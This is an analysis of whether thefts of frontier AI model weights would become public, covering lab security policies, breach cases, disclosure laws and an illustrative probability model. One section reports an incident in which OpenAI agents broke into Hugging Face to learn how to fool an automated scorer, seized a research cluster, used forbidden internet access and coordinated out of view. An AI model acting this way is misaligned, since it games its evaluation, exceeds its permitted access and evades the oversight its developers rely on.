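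Anthropic has since changed what it promises. Under its original policy, it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. But Anthropic won't commit to doing this on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Ladish described much the same incentive problem.

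Even SL4 may not meet Anthropic's own aim. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft, even by groups backed by top-tier states, would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. On RAND's scale, SL4 stops most standard operations by such states, but defending against their top-priority operations requires SL5. Stealing a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for a top-priority operation.

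In its May 2026 security plans, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it may become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers "at some point in the future", and it is funding experimental projects to prepare. Assuming that Anthropic is already a target, as Ladish does, would be safer.

A law could improve incentives by making every American lab pay for security, and Metaculus forecasters put the chance of such a law before 2030 at 85%. But a law that required only basic precautions would do little to stop a state from stealing model weights.

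## Whether a theft would become publicly known

A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep quiet, and so does the lab that loses them. The thief leaves the original file in place and wants the lab's security to stay weak. If the lab disclosed the theft, it would have to tell customers and investors that it had failed to protect its most valuable asset. A government that learns of the theft may also say nothing, because an accusation can reveal how its spies found out. A question that requires public proof can therefore resolve NO even after a successful theft.

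### How three breaches came out

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told employees at a staff meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

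A question about that breach with a deadline at the end of 2023 would have closed six months before the breach was publicly reported. OpenAI's first reason for not disclosing it publicly would also apply to many thefts of weights, since a thief can take a model without touching customer data.

The second case took weeks to become public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly began using it the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this later the same month, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating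 a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

The group was able to use the model, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone copied its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic can shut off that kind of access, but not access to a copied file. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had got in, China already had too. He may be right, but he was guessing, and Chinese access of the same kind wouldn't be a theft of weights either.

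The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became public fastest, probably because the victim and the company responsible were different. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 13 July they had taken login credentials, four private code repositories and some private test data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

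OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a security test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. A lab can therefore have evidence of a breach for weeks without understanding it. These agents were also more conspicuous than a competent spy agency would try to be. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and earlier activity of the same kind had knocked an internal service offline.

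All three cases eventually became public. Nobody can count the breaches that stayed secret, so these cases probably make disclosure look quicker and more likely than it is.

### Did any weights leave OpenAI in July?

After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. The agents, or an outsider who found the opening, might therefore have copied a model.

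The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* asked OpenAI to demonstrate that the AI had not put a copy of itself on somebody else's computer. The post called such copying fairly unlikely, but argued that people should demand this proof every time an AI escapes its test environment, as they would in other industries where failures can kill.

OpenAI's published accounts describe how it secured its models' weights after the incident, but they don't establish whether anyone had already copied them. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company quarantined the model's weights and is tightening access to weights in general. The technical report adds that OpenAI had locked down the weights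 of that family of models by 23 July, and that it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The late discovery suggests that OpenAI did not at first have a complete list of the versions in use.

The outside investigation doesn't mention stolen weights, but that is no evidence either way. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, examined the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a period ending on 13 July, six days before the agents took over the cluster. The agreed scope also excluded the extent of the security compromise.

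OpenAI's own silence about its weights is slightly more informative. After a smaller breach in May, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). Its August report says the July events did not affect customer data, products or availability, but gives no similar assurance about weights. OpenAI may have been unable to rule out that they were copied, its lawyers may have been cautious, or the point may have seemed too obvious to mention.

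A copy of the weights still seems unlikely. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and a copy of their own weights would not have helped with that. The largest file size given in the OpenAI report is 731 megabytes, for a set of test data. A 10-terabyte model, the size AI 2027 assumes for Agent-3, would be almost 14,000 times larger. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its internal model, but any frontier model would be far larger than the test data. The 7% forecast on Metaculus question 45467, which also requires confirmation before 2027, looks high.

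### Why distillation would not count

In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic had already complained in May, in *2028* (2026), of "distillation attacks" that illicitly extract American companies' innovations, and headlines have called such distillation theft.

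Distillation gives a firm some of a model's abilities but not its weights. A question about weights should therefore stay unresolved even if many officials call distillation theft, though a question about stolen intellectual property in general might resolve YES.

The accusations show that American agencies are willing to blame Chinese companies in public, but they may be less willing to do so after a theft of weights. A lab can find distillation in its own records of customer requests and report it without admitting that a hacker beat its security. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation, which gives the company a reason to publicise it. The evidence for a theft of weights might instead come from secret intelligence, and the agencies could lose a source by publishing it.

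### Who would have to report a theft

Four sets of rules could require a lab to report stolen weights. Only the American securities rule leads directly to a public notice.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom, and how soon | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Theft of weights that leads to death or injury | State emergency office, 15 days | No, only anonymised yearly totals |
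| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same as California | State financial regulator, 72 hours | Not automatically |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Serious cyber breach, including exfiltration of weights | EU AI Office, 5 days | Generally not |
| US securities rule | Companies listed in the US | Any cyber incident that is material to investors | Securities regulator, 4 business days after the company decides it is material | Yes |

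California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It explicitly covers the exfiltration of weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. This excludes the most likely kind of state theft, in which a spy agency quietly uses a stolen model for research, because it would cause no traceable injury. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

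Even a reportable theft would probably stay out of the news. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries, which start in 2027, combine incidents and leave out names. A summary that mentioned a theft of weights might resolve a question about "any" frontier lab, but not a question about a specific company.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. Its 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report a theft of weights if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer might have had to report a theft before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought the definition of a reportable incident close to California's but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline.

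The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering a quiet theft. It lists the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and a breach doesn't have to injure anyone to count. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025, though the Act still applies to Meta. The reports go to officials who must protect confidential business information, so a journalist or forecaster might never hear of them.

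The US securities rule covers any listed company. The company must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That decision may come some time after the theft, but the company may not delay it unreasonably. Anthropic has had to follow this rule since it went public in November 2026.

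Anthropic's business depends on its models, so it would struggle to argue that investors wouldn't care about the loss of its best one. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta could argue this more easily because they earn most of their money from advertising. A company's notice might also be vague, reporting "unauthorised access to intellectual property" without mentioning weights, which would leave forecasters arguing about what the thief took.

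The rule also lets a company delay its notice by up to 30 days if the US Attorney General decides that the notice would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. The Attorney General can extend the delay by up to 30 days, and then by up to 60 more in extraordinary cases involving national security, for a total of 120. The securities regulator can then grant further time. The government might ask for such a delay if a foreign state stole the weights. For a question that closes on 1 January 2030, a delay of 120 days could push the news of a theft discovered in early September 2029 past the deadline.

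A proposed federal law would add little to the chance that a theft becomes public. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control over a model. The list doesn't include the theft of weights as such. It also excludes events during structured testing, so it might not have covered the July attack itself.

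Reporting laws mainly raise the chance that a theft the lab has already detected becomes public, because a lab can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a question resolves YES if, before its deadline, either a theft of weights is publicly confirmed or a qualifying leak occurs. Four probabilities then matter:

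- T is the chance that someone steals qualifying weights.
- D is the chance that the lab or somebody else detects the theft, if there is one.
- C is the chance that someone publicly confirms a detected theft in time.
- L is the chance of a qualifying leak. Anyone can see weights posted openly, as LLaMA's were, so L needs no separate steps for detection and confirmation.

A confirmed theft has probability T·D·C. The question resolves NO only if there is neither a leak nor a confirmed theft. If the two are independent,

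P(YES) = 1 − (1 − L)(1 − T·D·C)

Take T = 0.5, D = 0.6, C = 0.5 and L = 0.4. The chance of a confirmed theft is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, so

P(YES) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.49

or 49%. Theft alone would supply only 15%, although the example assumes that a theft is as likely as not.

Even if a theft were certain (T = 1), the chance of a YES would rise only to 58%, because 70% of thefts would still go undetected or unconfirmed. Stricter disclosure rules can also raise the forecast while the number of thefts stays the same. If C rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of a YES would go from 49% to 54%.

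Leaks and thefts are probably correlated, since carelessness at a lab makes both more likely. This makes the chance of a YES lower than it would be if they were independent, because more of the confirmed thefts would coincide with a leak, which is enough for a YES on its own. If every confirmed theft came with a leak, the chance of a YES would equal the 40% chance of a leak.

The same numbers show how little a quiet record proves. Imagine 100 possible futures. A theft happens in 50 of them, and someone confirms it in 15, which leaves 35 futures with a secret theft and 50 with none. If the deadline passes without a confirmed theft, the chance that one took place is

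35 ÷ (35 + 50) ≈ 41%

It has fallen only from 50% to 41%. If the thieves were harder to catch and D were 0.3, it would fall only to 46%.
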